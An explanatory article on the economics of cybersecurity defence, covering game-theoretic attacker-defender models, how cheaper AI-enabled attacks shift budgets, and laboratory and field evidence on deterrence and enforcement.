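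*Strategic Cyberwarfare* (Lillethun and Sharma, 2024) also favours a star network, but for a different reason. In its model, the attacker gets into a system if it outspends the defender there, and neither side sees the other's spending before choosing its own. The defender has to guard every way in because the attacker needs only one, so each additional way in makes defence less effective. A star works like a network with two ways in, through the centre or through the outer systems directly.

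This advantage depends on a central operator that cares about the whole network. If the operator bears only a tenth of the losses, the star network becomes about as hard to defend as a network with eleven entry points. Lillethun and Sharma mention the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange servers, which gave intruders access to many other organisations.

Bier and colleagues find that a defender prefers to allocate its resources centrally, but Lillethun and Sharma find that central control sometimes makes defenders worse off. In *Fortune Favors the Aggressor*, The Debrief's coverage of this result, Sharma says that central government control "can actually provoke more aggressive attacks".

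This example applies their formulas to a network with two ways in. A breach gains the attacker 10, and a unit of effort costs either side 1. Under separate control, two firms each guard one way in and bear half the loss.

| Loss from a breach | Control | Defensive spending | Attack spending | Breach probability | Defenders' total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Central | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 20 |
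| 100 | Separate | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 30 |
| 16 | Central | 6.4 | 4 | 0.60 | 16 |
| 16 | Separate | 1.6 | 2 | 0.80 | 14.4 |

With a loss of 100, central control halves both the attacker's spending and the probability of a breach. With a loss of 16, the central defender takes more of the loss into account and spends more on defence, and the attacker doubles its spending in response. Breaches become less common, but the extra defence costs more than it saves.

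Lillethun and Sharma conclude that governments should reserve central standards for systems with very large losses and few entry points. The result can also be read more narrowly, as a point about commitment. Dixit's work on favourites and underdogs showed that the weaker side in a contest gains by committing to spend less. Separate control has the same effect as such a commitment because each firm ignores half the loss. A central defender would get the same saving if it could publicly commit to a small budget, but it does worse because it can't make its restraint visible to the attacker.

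### Weak targets that nobody attacks

Most people with poor passwords have not lost their savings, so attackers don't always find the weakest target. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why. An attacker who targets people in bulk has to make a profit on average, so an attack may not be worthwhile even if some victims would be very profitable.

Suppose an attack on bank accounts costs 1 per attempt, works on 1% of a million accounts, and earns 50 each time it succeeds. The attacker would spend a million to earn half a million, so it doesn't try, and the 10,000 people with weak accounts are not harmed. Florêncio and Herley give the example of passwords based on a dog's name. Learning the name might open an occasional account, but learning a million dogs' names costs far more than it earns.

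The weak accounts are safe because the attacker can't tell them from the strong ones. If a scan costing 0.1 per account could identify the weak ones, the attacker would rob all 10,000 of them, spending 110,000 to earn 500,000.

If attackers can't compare targets, a firm that improves its security lowers the average return from attacking anyone, instead of diverting attackers to other firms. In the example, the attack becomes profitable once more than 2% of accounts are weak, so each person who fixes a weak account helps keep the whole population below that threshold. People will spend too little in this case, for the same reason as under total effort. Advertising strong defences, though good advice for a single firm, may also help attackers tell strong targets from weak ones.

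### Platforms that compete for users

Attackers with fixed costs also prefer targets with many users, and users respond to security. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) models two competing platforms, such as office suites or social networks, that become more useful as more people use them. Each platform chooses how intensively to monitor for attacks, users choose a platform, and hackers choose which platform to attack.

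Monitoring directly discourages hackers, but it also attracts users, and more users make the platform a more valuable target. For example, suppose a hacker gains 10 from an unmonitored attack, loses 10 if the platform is monitoring, and spends 1 to attack, with all three amounts scaled by the platform's share of users. If the platform monitors 20% of the time and has half the users, the hacker's average net gain is 2.5. If it raises monitoring to 25%, that gain falls as long as its share of users stays below 62.5%, but rises if its share goes above that.

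The theory doesn't determine which effect is stronger, so Arce relies on empirical studies in which larger firms and more popular products suffer more attacks. He names the pattern after Willie Sutton, who supposedly robbed banks because that was where the money was. A small platform's clean record is therefore weak evidence that it is secure, because hackers may not have found it worth their time.

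Arce also finds that the platforms' defences are *strategic complements*, meaning that when one platform increases its monitoring, the other does too. If each has half the users and half the hackers, and one raises its monitoring by 10 percentage points, the other needs to do the same. A platform with 80% of both needs to add less than 1 point in response to the same rise. So Arce expects security levels to move together, rather than one platform becoming very secure while the other neglects security.

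These figures show how much a platform must add to keep its users from leaving when the distribution of hackers is fixed, but not whether adding it is worth the money. In the model, a platform's gain from monitoring depends on its own users and the hackers who target it, but not directly on its rival's monitoring. The race therefore occurs only if platforms care about market share for its own sake, which reasonably describes most technology companies. Unlike in the race between the two firms above, a platform whose better security brings in enough users to make it the main target draws hackers away from its rival.

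## What happens when attacks become cheaper

The models so far have kept costs and stakes fixed, but in practice both change. The cost of an attack can fall quickly, for example when a good attack tool spreads among criminals.

To see what this does to a budget, take the Class II dollar example from Ebel and Mitra, where L and G are both $100,000, and cut the cost of an attempt from $10,000 to $1,000:

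| Initial vulnerability | One-sided budget | Two-sided budget at $10,000 per attempt | Two-sided budget at $1,000 per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | $1,300 | $0 | $5,400 |
| 0.20 | $7,300 | $4,600 | $18,600 |
| 0.50 | $17,900 | $23,900 | $56,500 |
| 0.65 | $23,900 | $44,600 | $97,000 |
| 0.75 | $26,700 | $71,800 | $0 |

The vulnerability at which the attacker gives up falls from 0.095 to 0.010. For a firm that starts at 0.50, every $10,000 spent on defence halves the vulnerability, so each time the attack cost halves, the firm must spend about $10,000 more to deter the attacker.

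The firm in the first row used to be safe without spending anything. If it still spends nothing, the attacker now makes about 32 attempts and succeeds 80% of the time. The firm could not have predicted this from its clean record. It could restore deterrence by spending only $5,400.

As attacks get cheaper, the best budget for the firm in the last row rises to about $96,500, when an attempt costs $4,800, and then drops to zero. The vulnerability level above which a firm should spend nothing falls from about 0.80 to 0.66.

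A tenfold increase in the prize G would have the same effect as this cut in c. A larger loss L can make deterrence worth buying again. For example, the firm in the last row should spend $150,300 if a breach would cost it $200,000.

The one-sided budget stays the same as attacks become cheaper, because neither c nor G appears in the formula. It changes only if somebody re-estimates the threat, which can make matters worse. Suppose the firm with a vulnerability of 0.50 bases its estimate on breach records from similar firms with no added defence. When an attempt costs $10,000, the breach probability in those records is 0.86, and the one-sided budget is $18,500. When an attempt costs $1,000, the probability is 0.99, and the one-sided budget is zero, as it is for any very exposed firm under Class II. The firm should then be spending $56,500.

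### Strong and weak defenders

In the ratio-form contest, cheaper attacks lower the loss-to-gain ratio R. Each row below halves the cost of attack effort, for a loss of 100:

| R | Spending, simultaneous | Breach probability | Spending, defender first | Breach probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 9.9 | 0.11 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 0.20 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 0.33 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 0.50 | 25.0 | 0.50 |
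| 0.5 | 22.2 | 0.67 | 12.5 | 0.75 |

In the simultaneous game, a strong defender spends more when attacks become cheaper, and a weak one spends less. A defender who moves first doubles its budget each time the cost of an attack halves, until R reaches 2, and then starts to cut its budget. Its total expected cost still rises with each row of the table, so the smaller budget doesn't mean the firm is better off.

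*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds a different pattern for two states that can attack each other. They are worst off when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because deterrence then requires large armies and any wars are large. With a greater advantage, wars are more likely but shorter and cheaper. The firm does not benefit in this way, because it loses L in a breach however easy the attack was.

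A firm that can pay for faster repair has another way to respond. Majumdar and Chavan vary the attacker's cost in their model while keeping the price of discovering weaknesses at 0.6 per unit and the price of repair at 1.2. Their formulas give:

| Attack cost | Spending on discovery | Spending on repair | Chance of a break-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.59 | 0.99 | 0 |
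| 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.56 | 0.58 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 1.68 | 0.73 |

As attacks get cheaper, the defender first buys more of both discovery and repair. Once an attack costs less than 0.6, deterrence is no longer worth its price, and the defender moves most of its money from discovery to repair. At an attack cost of 0.125, the option to buy faster repair lowers the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. A budget of zero in Ebel and Mitra's model is therefore best read as a reason to stop paying for prevention, though the firm may still need good backups.

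### When defence gets cheaper too

A new technology often lowers the cost of defence, d, as well. In the ratio-form contest, if c and d both fall by a factor of ten, R stays the same. Each side spends the same amount but makes ten times the effort, and the breach probability doesn't change.

This neutrality disappears if the firm starts with some security in place. Suppose each side has 100 at stake and the existing security is worth 10 units of effort. If a unit of effort costs each side 10, nobody attacks. At a cost of 4, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time, and the defender still does best to buy nothing. At a cost of 1, the attacker succeeds half the time, although the defender now spends 15. Equal cost cuts hurt this defender because its existing security stays fixed while new effort grows.

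In Ebel and Mitra's model, the result depends on how hard it is to reduce vulnerability. Here is the price of deterrence before and after both unit costs fall by a factor of ten:

| Example | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class II, v = 0.50, dollar example | $23,900 | $5,700 |
| Class I, v = 0.75, β = 1 | 6.88 | 7.44 |
| Class I, v = 0.75, β = 0.5 | 61.1 | 568 |

If attacks and defensive effort both cost a tenth as much, the firm must cut its vulnerability to roughly a tenth of the level that deterred attacks before. With β = 1, this takes about ten times the effort, so total spending hardly changes. With β = 0.5, it takes about a hundred times the effort, so spending rises about tenfold. Under Class II, it takes only a fixed extra amount of effort, so spending falls sharply.

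### Finding flaws before the attacker does

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides invest more. They consider software with N undiscovered flaws. Attacker and defender each find flaws at random, and the defender patches whatever it finds. The attacker is left with the flaws that only it has found, known as *zero-days*. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the expected number of zero-days is

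A · (N − D)/N

For ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives the middle column below. The last column follows from the same assumptions:

| Flaws found by each side | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides rarely find the same ones. Later the defender benefits, having found most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. They also find it in ground invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps along the border until it is large enough to fill them.

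The last column is less encouraging for the defender. If a single zero-day is enough for a break-in, a defender who finds nine flaws out of ten is no safer than when each side had found one. This illustrates a problem raised in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance (2025)*, which is that the "balance" can refer to several different outcomes, such as how often attacks happen or how much damage they do.

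Garfinkel and Dafoe also take both sides' investment as given. In the ratio-form contest, equal cost cuts lead both sides to increase their effort equally, but a real defender may not keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders (2025)* points out that defence's eventual advantage depends on companies investing. If the attacker goes from finding one flaw to finding nine while the defender still finds only one, the expected number of zero-days rises from 0.9 to 8.1.

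If attackers and defenders use similar tools, the defender might benefit, because both would find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that such overlap favours defence. But their basic model leaves out new flaws, which programmers add all the time.

In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) allow for new flaws by modelling a system's flaws as a queue. A flaw leaves the queue when the defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. They find that successful exploits can become more frequent even if automation speeds up attack and defence equally. One reason is that if flaws appear twice as fast and both sides work twice as fast, attackers exploit the same share of flaws but twice as many per year.

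*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related model in which each attacker who targets a flaw attracts others. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than the defender discovers flaws and more slowly than it patches them after allowing for new arrivals.

An example with invented rates shows how equal improvements can break this condition. Suppose each attacker attracts others at a rate of 3 and leaves at a rate of 2, so the growth rate is 1. The defender discovers flaws at a rate of 1.5 and can patch 4 per unit of time while 2 new ones arrive, so the net patching rate is 2. If the rates of attraction, discovery and patching all double, attackers grow at a rate of 4 and net patching rises to 6, but discovery reaches only 3. Discovery is then too slow to meet the condition, even though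 it doubled just as attraction did.

The average becomes infinite because a few flaws stay open for a very long time, not because every flaw attracts endless attacks. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers gradually lose interest, so their numbers can't grow forever. Attackers don't decide how much effort is worthwhile in either queueing model, so these models can't show whether a larger defence budget would make attackers give up.

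### AI as a change in costs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the current example of a technology that changes c and d. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI mainly to affect c. According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to target recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management product. The first successful break-in took less than four hours, and the attacker compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. This suggests a low c, but c is a price, so the four-hour figure doesn't provide a value for the models.

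In *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can, because attackers' problems are mostly technical. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports his point that an attacker's AI can easily tell whether an exploit worked, whereas defence often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but a bad patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a human has to approve each defensive action. In the models' terms, c falls faster than d, and R falls.

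Defenders can automate part of the work by attacking their own systems, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack (2026)* recommends. This makes flaws cheaper to find, but the firm still has to fix them without breaking anything, which is what worries Chismon.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds that the attacker's AI can also make existing defences less effective. Suppose a firm's defences have cut its breach probability from 50% to 20%. Under his formula, if AI doubles the strength of the attack, the probability rises to 33%. If it also halves the effectiveness of the defences, the probability rises to 44%. A well-defended firm has more defences for AI to weaken, so defensive spending can encourage attackers to invest in AI, at least up to a point.

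Bono also concludes that the two sides settle into a single equilibrium, but the proof has a gap. It assumes the attacker anticipates the defender's reaction, as if the attacker moved first, even though both sides are meant to move simultaneously.

So far, the defenders' response is easier to see than the attackers'. Martin reports that software makers issued patches at record rates in the months after a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The patches are evidence of more defensive effort, z, and perhaps of a lower d for finding flaws. The number of attacks bears on y, and the lack of an observed jump is some evidence against a sudden, steep fall in c.

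It isn't strong evidence, however. In the dollar example, a tenfold cut in c raises the number of attempts on a firm with a vulnerability of 0.75 only from 1.9 to 3.6. The biggest change is for well-protected firms that attackers used to ignore, and attackers may take more than a few months to start targeting them. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from December 2026, warns that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

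AI may also raise v, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, by finding old weaknesses that human attackers missed. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* says "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to this, and calls for urgent investment in resilience.

Reports disagree on whether firms are spending more. *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* (Holmes) describes companies raising their budgets as well as redirecting them, with large buyers planning to spend much more on AI that detects vulnerabilities. A 2026 survey of 500 American security executives by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search found much less growth. Overall spending rose 5%, compared with 4% the year before (Jones, 2026, *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*), but median growth was flat and 55% of respondents froze or cut their budgets (Muncaster,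 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*).

Both survey figures can be right if a minority of firms raised their budgets a lot. Spending also shifted within budgets. Software's share rose from 29% to 35%, and 69% of respondents named AI as a priority for new spending. Holmes's large buyers may differ from the typical firm in the survey, and firms may not spend what they plan to.

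The survey suggests that flat budgets have an ordinary financial explanation. Firms that froze or cut their budgets did so because of poor economic conditions, and budget growth depended mainly on who owned the company and how well it was doing financially. None of the models includes ownership or financial performance as a parameter. The models could also explain an unchanged median, because they predict that cheaper attacks should lead some firms to spend more and others to give up. A budget is d times z, so a flat budget could still buy more protection if AI has made defence cheaper.

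## Evidence from experiments and field data

All of these models assume that attackers and defenders calculate well. The attacker chooses the level of effort with the highest payoff, and the defender predicts that choice or responds to it. Researchers can test this assumption in a laboratory, where they set the prize and the costs and see every choice. In the field, they mostly see attacks that somebody noticed and have to infer the rest.

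### One attacker against one defender

Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues at Leiden University study a contest in which an attacker and a defender each get 10 units of money and choose how much to invest without seeing the other's choice. Both lose whatever they invest. If the attacker invests more than the defender, it also takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise, both keep the money they didn't invest.

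As in other contests where the higher effort always wins, both sides should choose their investments at random. In equilibrium, the attacker invests nothing about 37% of the time, and neither side ever invests more than about 6.3. A defender who invests 6.3 is certain to keep 3.7, the same amount a defender keeps on average by investing nothing, so investing more than 6.3 would be worse than not defending. If players can invest fractions of a unit, the attacker should invest 2.6 on average and the defender 3.7.

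*Political games of attack and defence* (De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues, 2021) reports that real players also invest less in attack than in defence. But both sides invest far more than the equilibrium amounts, with investments above 6 common, and so earn less than the theory predicts. De Dreu and colleagues attribute the overinvestment partly to poor calculation, since people attack more aggressively when they have something else to think about, and partly to wrong beliefs, with attackers too optimistic and defenders too suspicious. Professional criminals get more practice than laboratory subjects and may make fewer of these mistakes.

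Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2022), in *Conflict misperceptions between citizens and foreigners across the globe*, found similar overspending in a much larger experiment, in which 12,863 people from 51 countries played the same contest against foreigners. On average, they invested 54% of their money, compared with the 30% that the theory predicts. They invested only slightly more in defence than in attack.

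### Groups that fail to coordinate

Groups behave differently from individuals. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues had 276 people play a game in groups of three (*In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*). Each person had 20 units and chose how many to put into their group's attack or defence. If the attacking group put in more than the defending group, the attackers shared the units the defenders had left.

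| | Equilibrium | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average contribution to attack | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| Average contribution to defence | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| Attacks that succeeded | 32% | 22.5% |

Defenders again invested slightly too much, but attackers invested too little. Some attackers may have been free-riding, because an attacker who contributes nothing still gets a third of the spoils. To test this, the experimenters let players fine members of their own group. The share of attackers who contributed nothing fell from 23% to 13%, but attacks did not succeed more often.

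In a second experiment, the members of each group chose in turn and could see the others' earlier choices. Attackers' success rate then rose from 20% to 35%, close to the equilibrium, so their main problem seems to be coordination. If the group's total is even slightly too low, the attack fails and everything its members put in is lost. A criminal gang whose leader decides how much to spend has less of this problem, so the 22.5% probably understates how strong a well-run gang would be.

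### Four targets to defend

A firm often has to protect every way into its network, while an attacker needs only one. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested this situation with 96 students at Purdue University. The defender won 200 tokens if all four targets survived; otherwise, the attacker won either 40 or 80 tokens. Each target was decided either by an auction, in which the larger investment won, or by a lottery, in which each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the total investment there (the ratio form).

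The table compares their results with the equilibrium, in tokens per target. The predicted averages for the auction and all the predicted success rates follow from their formulas.

| Rule | Attacker's prize | Attack, predicted | Attack, observed | Defence, predicted | Defence, observed | Attacker wins, predicted | Attacker wins, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | 40 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 16.1 | 19.4 | 52% | 51% |
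| Lottery | 80 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 13.1 | 19.3 | 74% | 68% |
| Auction | 40 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 20.0 | 24.4 | 40% | 33% |
| Auction | 80 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 15.6 | 15.8 | 69% | 68% |

Both sides overspent, by 21% to 47% in the lottery and by less in the auction. Because both overspent, the attacker won about as often as predicted, but both sides earned less than predicted. In the first row, the defender's average profit was about 20 tokens instead of the predicted 32.

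Defenders faced stronger attacks than the theory predicts, but this explains very little of their extra spending. The students spent 19.4 tokens per target, while the best defence against the average attack in the first row, 4.4 tokens on every target, is only about 16.4. If the attacker puts the same 17.6 tokens on a single random target, the best defence is about 12 tokens per target.

For a risk-neutral attacker, doubling the prize has the same effect as halving the cost of attack, so the experiment also tests how defenders respond to cheaper attacks. In theory, they should spend less on average, because they are so outmatched that they should sometimes defend nothing. Defenders in the auction cut their spending from 24.4 to 15.8. Defenders in the lottery kept theirs almost unchanged, although they defended nothing 12% of the time, close to the predicted 17%.

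Attackers in the lottery made a different mistake. Because returns to effort diminish at each target, they should have spread their tokens over all four, but more than half the time they attacked one or none. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that attacking one target seems natural when one success is enough. Among attackers who didn't spend wildly, those who attacked a single target earned 3.8 tokens on average when the prize was 40, compared with 6.7 for those who attacked all four. The gap nearly disappears when the wild spenders are included, because they tended to attack every target.

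A defender who relied on the equilibrium would predict the attacker's success rate fairly well but would often be wrong about where the attacker would strike.

### How well defenders read attackers

De Dreu and Gross (2019), in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict*, point out that attackers and defenders need opposite skills. A defender does best to spend on defence only when an attack comes, while an attacker does best to attack only when the defence is low.

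People match their defence to attacks poorly when they have to guess how much others will attack. Romano and colleagues told players only which country each opponent came from. Players defended more against people from rich countries and from countries that had fought many wars, but neither wealth nor war history predicted how much those people attacked. Players defended slightly less against people from the countries that attacked the most (a correlation of −0.44 across countries). A firm that sets its budget by the reputation of its attackers could make the same mistake. However, the players never learned the results of their choices, so they had no chance to correct their beliefs.

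People do better with feedback. In *Offensive unpredictability and defensive tracking in intergroup conflict show sex-differentiated patterns*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 528 adults who played a three-against-three contest for 24 rounds. On average, defenders contributed more after strong attacks and attackers contributed less after strong defence, as De Dreu and Gross describe. Defenders who followed the attackers' moves more closely tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.28), as did attackers whose contributions varied more (0.36). These are only correlations, and a player's success also depends on teammates and opponents.

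Aggarwal and Dutt's *The role of information about opponent's actions and intrusion-detection alerts* describes a simulated cyber game with 140 participants. When both sides had information about their opponents' actions, attackers attacked less often, but defenders defended just as often. This fits the idea that visible defences deter attackers, but because both sides had the information, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure by the defender.

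Some defenders in the game also received alerts from an intrusion detection system. They defended less often than those without alerts, while attackers attacked just as much. This may be reasonable, since a reliable alarm lets a defender save its effort for real attacks. But buying an alarm can then reduce other defensive effort, which a model with a single defence budget z doesn't capture. Aggarwal and Dutt also fitted a model of how people learn from experience, which suggests that both sides relied too heavily on recent and frequent events.

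### Do real attackers respond to costs?

Much of the field evidence on attackers' incentives comes from law enforcement. A higher risk of arrest works like a higher cost per attempt, c, in the model by Ebel and Mitra. In that model, a higher c always reduces attack effort, whereas more defence can increase it, so we can learn less about defensive spending from this evidence.

*The Deterrent Effect of Enforcement Against Computer Hackers* (Png and Wang, 2007) used news reports of arrests, convictions and sentences in eight countries between 2004 and 2006 to estimate how enforcement affects attacks. It compared the actual number of attacks from each country with the number predicted without the report. In the 15 days of data around a report, attacks fell by 36% on average, ranging from 10% in the United States to 85% in Spain.

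These figures warrant some caution. Png and Wang estimated the normal level of attacks from 68 days of data and did not account for any general trend, so a worldwide decline in recorded attacks would also look like deterrence. Their source listed only the 20 countries with the most attacks each day, so a country could disappear from the data when its attackers were less active. When they added just one more week, the effect was much weaker in five of the eight countries.

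Later evidence for deterrence at home was weaker. In *The Deterrent and Displacement Effects of Information Security Enforcement*, Png, Wang and Wang (2008) found only limited evidence that enforcement reduces attacks within a country, but compelling evidence that American enforcement increases attacks from other countries. This displacement changes where attacks come from, whereas the theory of several targets is about which targets they hit. The study also found that attacks increase with American unemployment, which suggests that attackers compare hacking with other ways to earn money.

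The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime changed the risk of punishment for longer. Wang and Kim (2009), in *Cyber Attacks*, used data from 62 countries between 2003 and 2007 to estimate that joining the treaty reduced attacks originating from a country by 16% to 25%.

Hui, Kim and Wang (2017) looked at the victims instead. They used records of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops working, in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. A summary by HKUST (2017), the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gives the main results:

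- Enforcing the convention reduced attacks by 11.8% on average, and by up to 68.7% in countries that enforced it without reservations.
- Countries that enforced it with reservations, for example about preserving stored data for other countries, saw no decline.
- Attacks on countries that didn't enforce it increased.

Countries choose whether to join a treaty, and those that join may improve their security at the same time. Better security could also push attacks towards other countries, so the increase in attacks elsewhere doesn't rule it out as the explanation. Attacks didn't decline in countries that joined with reservations, which is better evidence that cooperation between police forces matters, though these countries may differ from full members in other ways.

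Even an accurate estimate of the fall in attacks wouldn't show how much the attackers' cost, c, had risen, because the effect of c depends on how well the target is defended. In the worked example, a 10% increase in c reduces the number of attempts by about 4% against a firm with no added defence (v = 0.75) and by 20% against the same firm once it has spent 4 on defence. A treaty could therefore have a large effect in a country with good security and hardly any in a country with poor security, even if it raised attackers' costs equally in both.

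### Police action against attacks for hire

Services known as *booters* carry out denial-of-service attacks for a public price of a few tens of dollars a month. Collier, Thomas and colleagues used five years of attack data in *Booting the Booters* to measure what happened after different kinds of police action.

According to a summary by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks. Sentencing offenders had no widespread effect, because a sentence in one country didn't affect attackers in another. The FBI's takedown of booter infrastructure in late 2018 had a much larger effect.

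The models may explain the difference. An arrest mainly raises the expected penalty for people who run a booter, and earlier research had found that most of them were unconcerned about the police. A takedown removes the cheap tool, which raises c, the cost of attacking, for every customer. Customers who expect to gain little from an attack then stop first.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used web traffic data, millions of attack records and chats from underground forums to study a later, global campaign of takedowns. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) concludes that police probably can't eliminate booters but can keep pushing them back. The researchers would count it as a success if booters changed from casual tools for teenagers and gamers into niche services for committed criminals. Firms would then face fewer attacks, but the remaining attackers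 would have a higher G and be harder to deter.

### How defenders behave in the field

There is less evidence on what real defenders do. Tanaka and colleagues (2005) examined how security spending relates to vulnerability in Japanese local e-government systems. Their findings bear on the Gordon-Loeb model but don't show whether attackers responded to the municipalities' spending. The relationship is also hard to interpret, because vulnerable organisations have a reason to spend more, and spending more makes them less vulnerable.

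A randomised experiment avoids this problem. *Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* describes one across Asia in which researchers told some firms how vulnerable they were and left others uninformed. In monthly data from 2017, the informed firms sent significantly less spam, a sign that intruders controlled fewer of their computers. Informed firms outside the web-hosting business may also have hosted fewer phishing websites, but this result was only marginally significant.

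Some firms under-protect themselves partly because they don't know how exposed they are. The models leave this out by assuming that the defender knows v. The experiment measured security rather than budgets, and firms may have fixed problems that cost them almost nothing. Some attackers may also have moved to uninformed firms, in which case comparing the two groups would exaggerate how much security improved.

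### Choosing controls for a small firm

In *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015) compared three ways for a simulated small firm to decide how to spend a fixed security budget. The firm could choose among seven security controls, such as malware defences and limits on administrator accounts, each at several levels. Its attacker could exploit twelve vulnerabilities across three parts of the network, which held data of different value.

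The *full game* method treats each affordable combination of controls as a possible move and solves the whole game at once. The *optimisation* method picks the combination that gives the best result for the weakest target. The *hybrid* method solves a small game for each control to find the best way to use it, then uses optimisation to choose among the solutions.

The best method depended on indirect costs, such as slower systems and annoyed staff. Without them, the hybrid and optimisation methods gave identical results, and the full game was always at least as good because it can mix several combinations, for example by giving some devices stricter controls than others. With normal indirect costs, the full game was still generally best for small budgets, but the hybrid did best for larger ones. The full game and optimisation methods never fully protected the weakest target, even with enough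 money for every control.

The hybrid did better because it counts indirect costs only when it decides how to use each control. The other methods also count them in the final choice, so they leave out some controls whose disruption costs the firm more than they save. But Fielder and colleagues scored the methods on expected damage to the weakest target, which doesn't include disruption. The comparison therefore shows which method gives the most security for a given purchase budget, but a firm that cares about its total cost might reasonably prefer weaker protection.

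Advice also has to be simple enough to follow. For a budget of 18, where buying everything would cost 82, the full game's solution is a mixture of four packages with probabilities of 23%, 35.5%, 41.3% and 0.1%. Fielder and colleagues suggest treating these probabilities as shares of devices, so about 41% of devices would have strict limits on which software can run. They worry that in a larger case, staff would misapply such advice and leave the organization less secure than a simpler plan would.

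The attacker in this comparison chooses a target but not how hard to attack. Fielder and colleagues left out attack costs because these depend on the type of attacker, and criminals, activists and spies have different goals. Without these costs, no defence in the model can make an attack unprofitable, so the results cannot show whether a firm should pay for deterrence. They tested the methods only in a simulation, using published lists of controls and software weaknesses.

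### Quantities that nobody can observe directly

The problem that led Fielder and colleagues to leave out attack costs is a general one. The cost of deterrence depends on G/c, the ratio of the attacker's gain to the cost of an attack, and a firm can rarely observe either quantity. Booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, advertise a monthly fee, but the cost per attack depends on how often a customer uses the service. The gain is hard to measure when it isn't money, as when a teenager knocks a rival out of an online game.

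Attempted attacks indicate how much attackers value a target. If a risk-neutral attacker knows that an attempt has a 5% chance of success and makes it anyway, the prize must be worth at least 20 times the cost of the attempt. The absence of attacks is much harder to interpret. A firm with an empty incident log may have deterred attackers, but they may also not have found it yet, or may already be inside its systems undetected. Because deterred attacks leave no record, a finance department can easily conclude that effective security spending was wasted.

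The breach function is also hard to estimate, even with good data, because breach records already reflect the attackers' response to defensive spending. An analyst with records from many firms like the one in the worked example would conclude that returns to defence hardly diminish, although the breach function itself flattens quickly.

The records are still the right guide for setting a budget as long as the attackers' prize and costs stay the same. But if the cost of an attempt halves, the breach rate at a budget of 4 rises from 38% to 69%. The analyst can't predict this change from the old records and needs the breach function, which could be estimated, for example, by hiring testers to make a fixed number of attempts on each system.

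The experiments also cast doubt on assumptions behind much of the theory. Hunt and Zhuang found that most of the 127 articles in their review assume perfect rationality, risk neutrality and complete information. Laboratory subjects overspend, which is hard to reconcile with perfect rationality, and the players who had to guess how much foreigners would attack had far from complete information. The evidence against risk neutrality is weaker. Kovenock and colleagues measured their subjects' attitudes to risk and found no notable link to how they played. But those students earned $25 on average, and a firm that could go bankrupt has much more reason to be cautious.

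According to Hunt and Zhuang, who reviewed articles published between 2005 and 2021, relaxing these assumptions creates new difficulties. A model with uncertainty needs further assumptions about what each side believes, and one with realistic attitudes to risk can become too hard to solve. The University at Buffalo (2023) reports that the researchers want future studies to test such models in real-world scenarios. The experiment with Asian firms suggests that a study could give randomly chosen firms better defences and then count failed attempts as well as breaches. If attempts rose while breaches fell, that would be direct evidence of the rising part of the attacker's response.
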